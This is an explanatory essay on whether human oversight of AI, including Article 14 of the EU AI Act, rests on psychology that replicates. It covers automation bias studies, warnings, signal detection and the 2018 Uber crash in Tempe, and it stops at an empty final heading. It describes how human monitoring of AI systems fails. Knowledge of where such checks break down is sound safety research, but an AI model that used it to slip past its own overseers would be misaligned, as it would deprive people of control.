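# Do human oversight designs for AI rest on psychology that failed to replicate?

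## What oversight designs assume about people, and how those assumptions are tested

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an automated system, judge its outputs and can intervene or override it. For example, a radiologist checks the regions that a program has highlighted on a brain scan. A programmer oversees an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, by approving each command before it runs. Legislators require oversight for systems that could injure people or wrongly deny them a job or a loan, and software companies build it into their products because the products make mistakes.

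Anyone who designs human oversight of an AI system makes assumptions about how people behave. An engineer who installs a stop button assumes that the operator will notice when to press it, and a manager who requires regular breaks assumes that attention fades without them. Psychologists have tested many of these assumptions in experiments, but researchers who repeated published psychology experiments often failed to get the original result. Some oversight designs may therefore rest on findings that failed to replicate, though others may rest on well-replicated ones.

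### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

Definitions of oversight differ mostly in emphasis. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight must be deliberate. An organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error does not count as an overseer. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

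The usual terms for human oversight describe where the person is relative to a loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes approving from monitoring more precisely. The person is in the loop if nothing takes effect until they sign off, even if signing off has become routine. The person is on the loop if the system's decision goes through by default and they can only prevent, change or override it.

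If a monitor's mind wanders, bad output goes through, but if an approver's mind wanders, either the work stops or the approver clicks "yes" without reading and leaves a record of a check that never happened. Designers who choose approval assume that people who must sign will also read, while those who choose monitoring assume that people with almost nothing to do will keep watching. These are separate assumptions about behavior, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

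### The main documents

Four documents contain most of the designs at issue, and one of them is binding law. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively; the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing that lists common but mistaken assumptions about operators and recommends remedies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities that overseers need, and proposes many countermeasures, from enforced breaks to deliberately planted errors.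 The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), sets out controls for organisations whose AI agents work with one another, including limits on how much one reviewer has to check.

Some of the assumptions in these documents concern what people can do, for instance that an overseer with the right information will recognise an anomaly. Others concern how people fail, for instance by trusting the machine too much or getting tired. A single design often needs both kinds. A rule that warns overseers about over-reliance depends on two claims with separate evidence, that people do over-rely and that a warning helps them stop.

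Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires a person to have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The power to change the outcome depends largely on engineering and authority, since a disconnected stop button fails whatever the operator's state of mind. Self-control depends much more on psychology. They also list sixteen example factors that they expect to help or hinder an overseer, including exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias (following an automated system's output, or failing to act because it gave no warning, when other information shows the system is wrong). They are right to present these as expectations, because each is a testable empirical claim.

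The EDPS agrees in principle, writing that oversight design "must be driven by empirical evidence." But according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), even defining a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers have recognised their own automation bias, remains a challenge. Without such a standard, rule-writers draw on general findings about human behaviour, so it matters whether those findings are reliable.

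### The replication crisis

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, systematically tried to repeat published psychology studies and reported the results in *Science* as "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science". Other teams did the same for laboratory economics, experimental philosophy and social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. Together these projects made hundreds of attempts. About half of the repeats large enough to be informative gave statistically significant evidence in the original direction, and the effects were on average about half their original size. People came to call this the replication crisis.

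That summary of the earlier work comes from Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, who published their own paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, in *Nature* in April 2026. The paper is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that 865 researchers were involved. The researchers drew their sample from journals across the social and behavioural sciences, so the results do not depend on the practices of one field.

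Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They replicated 55.1% of the claims, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern. "Significant" here means that data so extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure is 49.3% if each paper counts once. It is 49.0% for the 58 psychology papers alone.

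The effects also shrank. Effect size tells how large an effect is, as opposed to how sure one can be that it exists, and the SCORE team expressed it as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for no relation. Counting each paper once, the median r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. That looks like a fall of a little more than half, but the square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other:

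- 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6% of the variation
- 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% of the variation

The typical factor accounted for about a sixteenth of the differences in the outcome in the published studies and a hundredth in the repeats. The team calculates the drop as 82.4%, using unrounded medians. The drop is smaller when each claim is counted once, with the typical effect size falling from 0.24 to 0.13 and the share of differences explained falling from about 6% to under 2%.

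For experiments that compare two groups, psychologists more often report d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. With groups of equal size, an r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of about 0.5, and an r of 0.10 to a d of about 0.2. If a training course for reviewers has a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen trained reviewer will do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 64 times in 100. At a d of 0.2, the trained reviewer will do better about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the course has no effect. A small effect can still be worthwhile when an office handles thousands of decisions, but it has to be weighed against the cost of the course.

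### Why published effects come out too large

Part of this decline comes from publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the claims were statistically significant, a share far too high to reflect everything researchers try.

Publishing only significant results exaggerates the published effects. If the true effect is d = 0.2 and a team tests it on two groups of 20 people, the observed difference must be about 0.64 or more to reach significance. Most such studies will fall short and go unpublished. Those that reach significance in the right direction will all report an effect at least three times too large, even if nobody cheated. A reviewer who averages only the published studies will then get an estimate that seems precise but is badly inflated.

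In a registered report, peer reviewers judge a study's plan and the journal accepts it before anyone knows the results, so a null result can be published as easily as a positive one. The SCORE replications had a similar protection because reviewers examined the designs in advance and the teams registered them publicly, though under the project's own procedure.

### What a failed replication shows

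A close replication repeats a study, following the original method as closely as possible. Nobody can repeat a study exactly, and deciding what counts as close enough takes judgement. Tyner and colleagues give the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and researchers can disagree about that both before and after the replication is run.

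A failed replication does not prove that an effect is zero. The replication may differ from the original study in some way that nobody thought important, the new team may have made a mistake, or a real effect may have missed significance by chance. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But in a sample of 545, the median size among the replications, a true correlation of 0.10 would fall short of significance about one time in three.

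Such a failure still narrows the range of plausible effects. If a study of 545 people finds a correlation of zero, the true value plausibly lies between about −0.08 and 0.08. That range allows for a small effect but rules out an earlier published correlation of 0.25, at least for people and conditions like those in the repeat study. This is often enough for someone designing oversight, because a safeguard may be worth adopting for a large effect but not for a tiny one.

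The headline rate of one half also depends on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues used thirteen measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Teams could attempt only studies that were feasible to repeat, which may have biased the sample in either direction. The Center for Open Science points out that the papers predate many reforms in how researchers share data and plans, so newer work may do better.

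The overall rate also doesn't determine whether any single finding will replicate. In another part of the programme, people who tried to forecast which claims would replicate were right about three times in four, which would not be possible if failures were random. It is therefore sensible to check a finding's own replication record, and to use the overall rate only when it has none.

### From the laboratory to the job

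Whether a finding replicates is separate from whether it carries over from the laboratory to the job, and a finding can do either without the other. An original study and its replication may also share the same faulty measure, as Tyner and colleagues warn. The result will then replicate every time and still mean something other than what the original researchers thought.

Even a sound laboratory result may not apply to real oversight work. Ten laboratories might find that volunteers over-trust a computer to the same degree when they check its answers for an hour, with a mistake in every fifth answer and nothing at stake. A benefits officer who meets one faulty decision in a thousand, knows the files, and has a manager counting cases per hour could do better than those volunteers or much worse. Experimenters make errors more common than they are on the job because a study with one error in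 a thousand would need an enormous number of trials.

To support the claim that using AI dulls the abilities that oversight needs, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Even if close replications confirmed that result, researchers would still have to show that a finding about essay writers applies to a programmer who approves an agent's commands.

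Researchers have to show that a laboratory finding applies to the setting in question. Records from courts, hospitals or airports come from that setting, but often nobody can rerun the events they describe, and other differences between the cases may explain the pattern. Researchers who use these records therefore have to show that their explanation is right.

### The dependence test

A psychological finding's record matters to an oversight design only when the design would lose its justification if the finding were false. Checking for this is the dependence test, and it comes before any review of the record.

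Some oversight designs do not depend on the psychological claims that accompany them. The EDPS, for example, remarks that even the colours of a display can push an operator towards accepting a decision hastily, but cites no source. If colours turned out to have no influence, the accompanying advice to give operators a clear and intuitive interface would still stand.

Some provisions of Article 14 depend on assumptions about human psychology, while others don't. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which would have no purpose if people did not over-rely on machines. It also calls for a stop button or something similar, which is based only on the premise that machines go wrong.

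Many designs fall in between because they rest on more than one argument. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. One of their reasons is decision fatigue, the claim that making many decisions in a row makes later ones less careful or more conservative. They cite no source in the sentence that mentions it. They also observe that agents act faster than people can scrutinise them. Even a rested reviewer cannot read a ten-page file in ten seconds. Without the fatigue claim, there would still be a case for some limit, although the right number and the case for breaks might change.

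Stating the finding too broadly can make the test misleading. Almost every safeguard assumes that people make mistakes, and no replication project has put that in doubt. The claim to test is the specific one that leads a designer to choose one measure over another, such as that people err more after many decisions, or that they err less if they write down their own view beforehand. A design that passes the test may still not work, because passing shows only that the design does not depend on that particular finding.

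### Catching more errors, or just flagging more

The number of errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure of how well they detect errors, because a reviewer can catch more either by getting better at telling bad outputs from good ones or by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to the monitoring of AI, measures the two separately, as sensitivity (how well a person tells bad cases from good ones) and criterion (how readily the person calls a case bad).

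Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad. She catches 8 of the bad ones (80%) and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 good ones (5%). Of her roughly 58 flags, only about one in seven is correct. She looks unreliable to a colleague who follows up the flags, even though she caught most of the bad outputs. The share of correct flags is low because bad outputs are rare.

The theory turns her two rates into two numbers. Write H for the share of bad outputs she catches, F for the share of good ones she wrongly flags, and z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. (Despite the similar symbol, d′ is not the effect size d.) Her sensitivity comes to about 2.5 and her criterion to about 0.4. If she keeps the same sensitivity and only becomes more or less willing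 to object, the results change a great deal:

| Willingness to flag | Bad outputs caught (of 10) | Good outputs wrongly flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are right | Share of all 1,000 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.5 | 198 | 5% | 80% |
| As in the example | 8 | about 50 | 14% | 95% |
| Low | 5.6 | about 10 | 36% | 99% |

The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad equally well in all three rows. Which row is best depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Overall accuracy, in the last column, is highest in the row where she misses the most errors, and someone who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would be right 99% of the time.

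*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this complaint about research on AI-assisted decisions, where experimenters commonly report accuracy or how often people agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand. The same problem applies to safeguards. If a company shows its reviewers a warning and their catches rise from 8 to 9.5, the warning may have made them more discerning, or it may have moved them up one row in the table, adding some 150 false alarms. The experimenters have to report false alarms as well as catches to show which happened.

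## Automation bias and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act names only one psychological finding, automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier rule of EU law that names a cognitive bias.

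### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. It can meet them by building safeguards into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's text, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
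- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives information or recommendations to people who make decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Identifications by remote biometric systems also need confirmation from two people, with some exceptions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, the National Law Review reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they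 will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

The Act barely explains the research behind the term. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the term to the Commission's draft of April 2021 and find almost nothing in the legislative record about why the Act names this bias and not others. The European Parliament did refer to experiments in an opinion warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. The recitals of the final Act, which explain its purposes, no longer contain that warning.

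### Acting on a false alarm, and missing what no alarm announced

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave people in simulated cockpits an automated aid that was usually right, and studied whether they would check it against the other instruments they had.

A person in that position can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it. For example, a pilot shuts down an engine because the aid reports a fire, without looking at the gauges, which all read normal. An error of omission is failing to act on a problem when the aid gives no warning, as when a pilot does nothing although the altimeter shows the aircraft drifting off its altitude. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the same two categories to review 35 experiments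 with more recent systems.

Article 14's definition of automation bias fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because it refers to relying on "the output produced". To avoid errors of omission, an overseer has to search where the machine has produced nothing, such as the part of a scan that the program left unmarked. Romeo and Conti report an experiment by Matzen and colleagues (2024) in which users found it harder to notice that an AI had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm. A notice that "the AI's suggestions may be wrong" directs attention to the suggestions, so it may help least with errors of omission, which people find hardest to notice.

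### Radiologists, cardiologists and teachers

The EDPS supports its warning about automation bias with a breast-screening study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one an AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and some of the suggestions were wrong. Romeo and Conti give the results:

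| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the radiologists were about equally accurate, whatever their experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Experience reduced errors of commission, such as accepting a risk category that was too high, but errors of omission were about as common in all three groups.

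The table compares good advice with bad advice, and the good advice may account for some of the 80%. The gap of 37 to 60 points is therefore probably larger than the harm a wrong suggestion does to a radiologist who would otherwise have worked alone. But the gap is far too large for the benefit of good advice to explain all of it. Bond and colleagues (2018) also found large drops in accuracy when they gave 30 physicians heart tracings to interpret, some with an incorrect automated diagnosis. With the incorrect diagnosis, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

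Neither study shows whether the doctors deferred because the advice came from a machine or would have deferred to anyone. Susanne Gaube and others tested this in 2021 by giving physicians diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice labeled as AI lower in quality, but relied on it anyway. Bad advice misled physicians under both labels, so part of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to accept a second opinion.

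A larger experiment with a similar design found a difference between the labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos published it in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, and Monash Business School describes it in *AI blind spot*. More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half of the groups that a fellow teacher had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had.

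The teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates under both labels. They were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought it came from an AI, which widened the study's "grading fairness gap" by 22%. That figure is relative, so it can't be used to work out how many more students would keep an unfair grade. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

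If people simply deferred to machines, the AI's lenient errors should also have gone uncorrected more often. Megalokonomou's interpretation is that people see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence, but don't see leniency that way. On that reading, the teachers' belief about what AI is good at misled them only when the AI was too strict. An overseer with this belief would be decent at checking an AI that approves too many benefit claims, but poor at checking one that rejects too many.

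### Officials and judges who did not defer

Some experiments have found no automation bias. In a public-sector scenario, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants an algorithm's score for a teacher and asked whether to end the teacher's contract. Romeo and Conti report that participants followed the score selectively. They were more inclined to dismiss a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name and a similar score. Experiments by Selten and colleagues (2023) and by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found no automation bias. Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing view, better explained both results.

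This should not reassure anyone who relies on human oversight. Officials who follow a machine only when it agrees with their prejudices are using their own judgement, but they will still let through errors that fit those prejudices. A reminder about over-reliance does not address that problem, and could make it worse if officials take it as encouragement to trust their instincts.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from American courts, where judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a computed risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the first randomised field trial of such a score, with 1,891 cases. Judges decided some cases with the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or reoffend, and others without it. When judges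 had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they wrongly released and wrongly restricted defendants about as often as they did without it.

A rate of 70% does not by itself show that judges deferred to the score, because they would have made many of the same decisions on their own. The error rates are more informative. The researchers estimated that the score alone would have made more mistakes than the judges did, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. If the judges had deferred to the score, they should have made more of these mistakes too, but the researchers found no significant change.

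Other court data are consistent with this. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the influence of a sentencing score in Virginia declined over time, whereas growing reliance would have increased it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges, though they note that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The score in the trial also adds up nine factors that any judge can look at. A judge who can see why a defendant scored high is better able to check the result than a radiologist whose software marks a mammogram as suspicious without giving a reason.

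### One bias, or trust, low effort and difficulty

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. They counted nine that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online platform workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

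This observation is useful but rough, because the subgroups add up to ten studies rather than nine and the studies differ in much more than who took part. The mammography study is a serious exception, since its radiologists followed bad suggestions most of the time on a task very close to their daily work. Expertise may reduce the effect on average, but a hospital cannot assume that its own experts will avoid it.

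Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the bias. According to Romeo and Conti, the most common method is to count how often people agree with an incorrect recommendation. People can do that for different reasons, one of which is sensible. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 85% of cases correctly and a machine judges 95%. Over 1,000 cases, she would make 150 mistakes alone but only 50 if she always accepted the machine's answer. An experimenter who looked only at those 50 cases would conclude that she was badly biased, although she had cut her mistakes by two thirds.

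Reasonable trust of this sort improves decisions, but a reviewer who always agrees with the machine catches none of its errors, and the remaining 50 may fall on the same group of people every time. She could satisfy an employer who wants accurate decisions, but not a legislator who put her there to catch the machine's mistakes.

Not all deference is reasonable, however. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked volunteers to decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common, which was easy to do without help. A simulated AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, always on those with one particular mix of colours.

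In their third experiment, people without the AI misclassified 4% of the samples with that mix, while people who had the AI and no warning misclassified 35%. Across all 60 samples, the unaided group was right about 97% of the time and the AI 83%, so people had no good reason to defer to it. People who used it made about twice as many mistakes as they would have made alone.

Low effort is a likely explanation here, since the volunteers earned £1.30 for about 13 minutes and copying the label is easier than looking. It fits the radiologists less well, since they were reading difficult images and difficulty seems to have its own effect. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that people trust automation too much when its answers are hard to verify. Ziadeh and Knoche likewise note that most studies that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future,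 which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

"Automation bias" is better understood as an outcome than as a single mental flaw. That outcome is well supported, and the evidence does not depend on one famous experiment. Researchers in medicine, education and other fields have seen people accept wrong answers they could have rejected. The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. Most of these studies are new experiments rather than close replications of old ones, and Romeo and Conti included only work in peer-reviewed journals, where publication bias may have inflated the effects. The courtroom trial shows that the effect can also be too small to detect. Oversight designers should plan for over-reliance and measure it in the setting where the AI will be used.

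### Whether a warning helps

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in all three of their experiments. In the first, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, one group read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, and the other did not. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. After the assisted phase, the researchers switched the AI off and everyone classified 25 more samples alone, to test whether people would repeat the AI's mistake.

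The table gives the share of errors on the samples that the AI got wrong. In the first experiment, "warned" means the group that read about the 20% error rate. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | AI on, no warning | AI on, warned | AI off, no warning | AI off, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
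| Third | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

In the first two experiments, the warning appears to halve the errors, though the result is clearer in the second. The evidence from the first is weak because the warned and unwarned groups differed reliably only in the second half of the assisted phase. Students who read "20% wrong" also did not do reliably better than those who read "80% correct", so there is little basis for advising companies to publish error rates instead of accuracy rates.

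The third experiment was preregistered and used the same warning and task as the second, which makes it close to a direct replication. The warning's benefit during the assisted phase almost vanished, falling from roughly 13 percentage points to 3. Automation bias held up strongly in the same experiment, with a difference of about 30 points between having the AI and not having it.

The warning may still have some effect. Individuals varied so much that the third experiment's result is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 15 points to a harm of about 9. Averaging the second and third experiments, weighted by precision, gives a benefit of about 9 points. Even that would remove less than a third of the errors that the AI introduced.

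Vicente and Matute take a more favourable view, arguing that the warning protected people once the AI was off. In the third experiment, the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI (24% against 6%), while the warned group (15%) did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant either. The warning may well have helped, since the figures go in the same direction in all three experiments, but the third experiment does not establish that it did.

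In the first experiment, the groups did about equally well on the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, which suggests that the warning helped people tell good advice from bad and did not just make them reject more of it. But most of those samples were very easy, so people had little reason to reject the right answer.

The volunteers' estimates of the AI's error rate are another reason to doubt that awareness is enough. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned AI users said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its recommendations. On average they put its error rate at 19%, when the true rate was 17%. In the first experiment, the group that had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of the three groups but followed the most bad advice. These people knew roughly how often the AI made mistakes, but this did not help them enough when they faced a particular wrong label.

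Research on other warnings is mixed. Romeo and Conti report that when Kupfer and colleagues (2023) told people choosing job candidates about possible AI errors, they checked the recommendations more. More thorough checking was associated with better decisions, while stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect. Vered and colleagues (2023) told participants that an AI's advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it, but the participants still followed its wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) also had no success with feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's reliability.

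General education about AI is no safer as a remedy. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were more likely to over-rely on it than those who knew very little or a great deal. This is consistent with the behaviour of the confident teachers in Greece. Knowledge of the work itself seems to help more. In an experiment by Kücking and colleagues (2024) with 210 nurses and physicians, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with a system's false assessments of wounds.

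These warnings also differ from the one in Article 14. Vicente and Matute told people that AI makes mistakes, whereas the article concerns a tendency in the overseers themselves. A person can accept that machines err while believing that only other people are fooled. A warning about one's own habits might work better, or people might ignore it just as easily. Megalokonomou thinks reviewers have to learn how and when their judgement is likely to fail and practise pushing back. Her team is developing a course for teachers on that basis, which will test the idea better than an on-screen warning would.

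### Awareness as a legal duty

Even an effective warning would be awkward to require by law. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but automation bias occurs at the deployer's premises. A software company can design the screen and write the instructions, but it can't control how many files a benefits office gives each reviewer or whether the reviewer is tired. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers share the duty for whatever they control.

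Enforcement would be even harder, because awareness is a state of mind. To show that it was missing, a regulator would probably have to show that the overseer had over-relied on the system. One bad decision cannot establish that, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. An investigator would need many decisions by the same person or an experiment in the same office. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to turn instead to expert witnesses, who could examine records such as how long each review took.

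The investigator would also have to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the best-performing group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, so the system has missed the target. But the overseer has to protect the candidates' rights under EU discrimination law, which relies less on fixed ratios, so she may reasonably judge the selection fair. If she lets it stand, nobody can tell from the outcome whether she exercised judgement or deferred to the machine.

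Given these difficulties, a provider's cheapest response is to put a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do only this, and argue that it would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If awareness does not reduce the bias, they say, providers and deployers must adopt measures that do. They also warn that a provider worried about its liability might overcorrect by designing a system that constantly casts doubt on its own output. Overseers would then reject correct decisions, to the detriment of the deployer and the people concerned.

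Laux and Ruschemeier propose to settle the details in the harmonised standards, the technical documents that tell companies how to comply with the Act. The standards would refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, so that the required measures could change with the evidence. The most demanding version would require testing each oversight arrangement for over-reliance before use, though they doubt that legislators want to impose that burden on every high-risk system.

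Such a standard would show that the awareness clause's premise, that people over-rely on AI, is sound enough to justify a legal duty, while its remedy, making people aware of that tendency, has much less evidence behind it. A warning costs almost nothing to provide and may do some good, but a provider could not cite it as proof that oversight works. If researchers eventually show that awareness has no effect, the clause will lose its purpose, but the general duty to make oversight effective will remain and companies will have to meet it by other means.

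## Watching a system that rarely fails

Unlike a reviewer, who has suggestions to check, a person monitoring a system may go for weeks without seeing anything that needs a response. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s whether people keep watching under such conditions, and a fatal crash in 2018 left an unusually detailed record of someone who stopped watching.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

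The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet. She had completed at least three weeks of training, including a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and had since driven this route 73 times with the system on.

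She put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before leaving the garage, and it streamed a television show for the whole trip. Video from a camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel a third of a mile. Her last look away began six seconds before the impact.

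| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about this point |
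| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They counted on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

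About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator had taken the wheel three seconds later, so she could respond to an alarm. To prevent the crash, she had to notice a danger without one, which makes her failure an error of omission. One mistaken assumption the EDPS lists is that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual situation. Uber's car handed over control only when it was too late for the operator to help.

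Uber had safeguards against inattention but used them little. Supervisors could review video of each operator but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. Until autumn 2017 a second employee sat in the passenger seat to log events. Uber removed that person after the tablet made logging easier, although Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

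The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. That explanation is plausible for someone who had completed the route 73 times, but the video doesn't show why she was distracted. Boredom and the small chance of getting caught would also explain it. She had set up the phone before the car moved, so the distraction did not come from her attention wearing down during the trip.

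She had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue. Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving and shortened this to two hours after the crash, but neither limit would have required a break before the crash. Uber also addressed what happened more directly by bringing back the second person and installing a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the supervisor a report.

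### How detection falls during a watch

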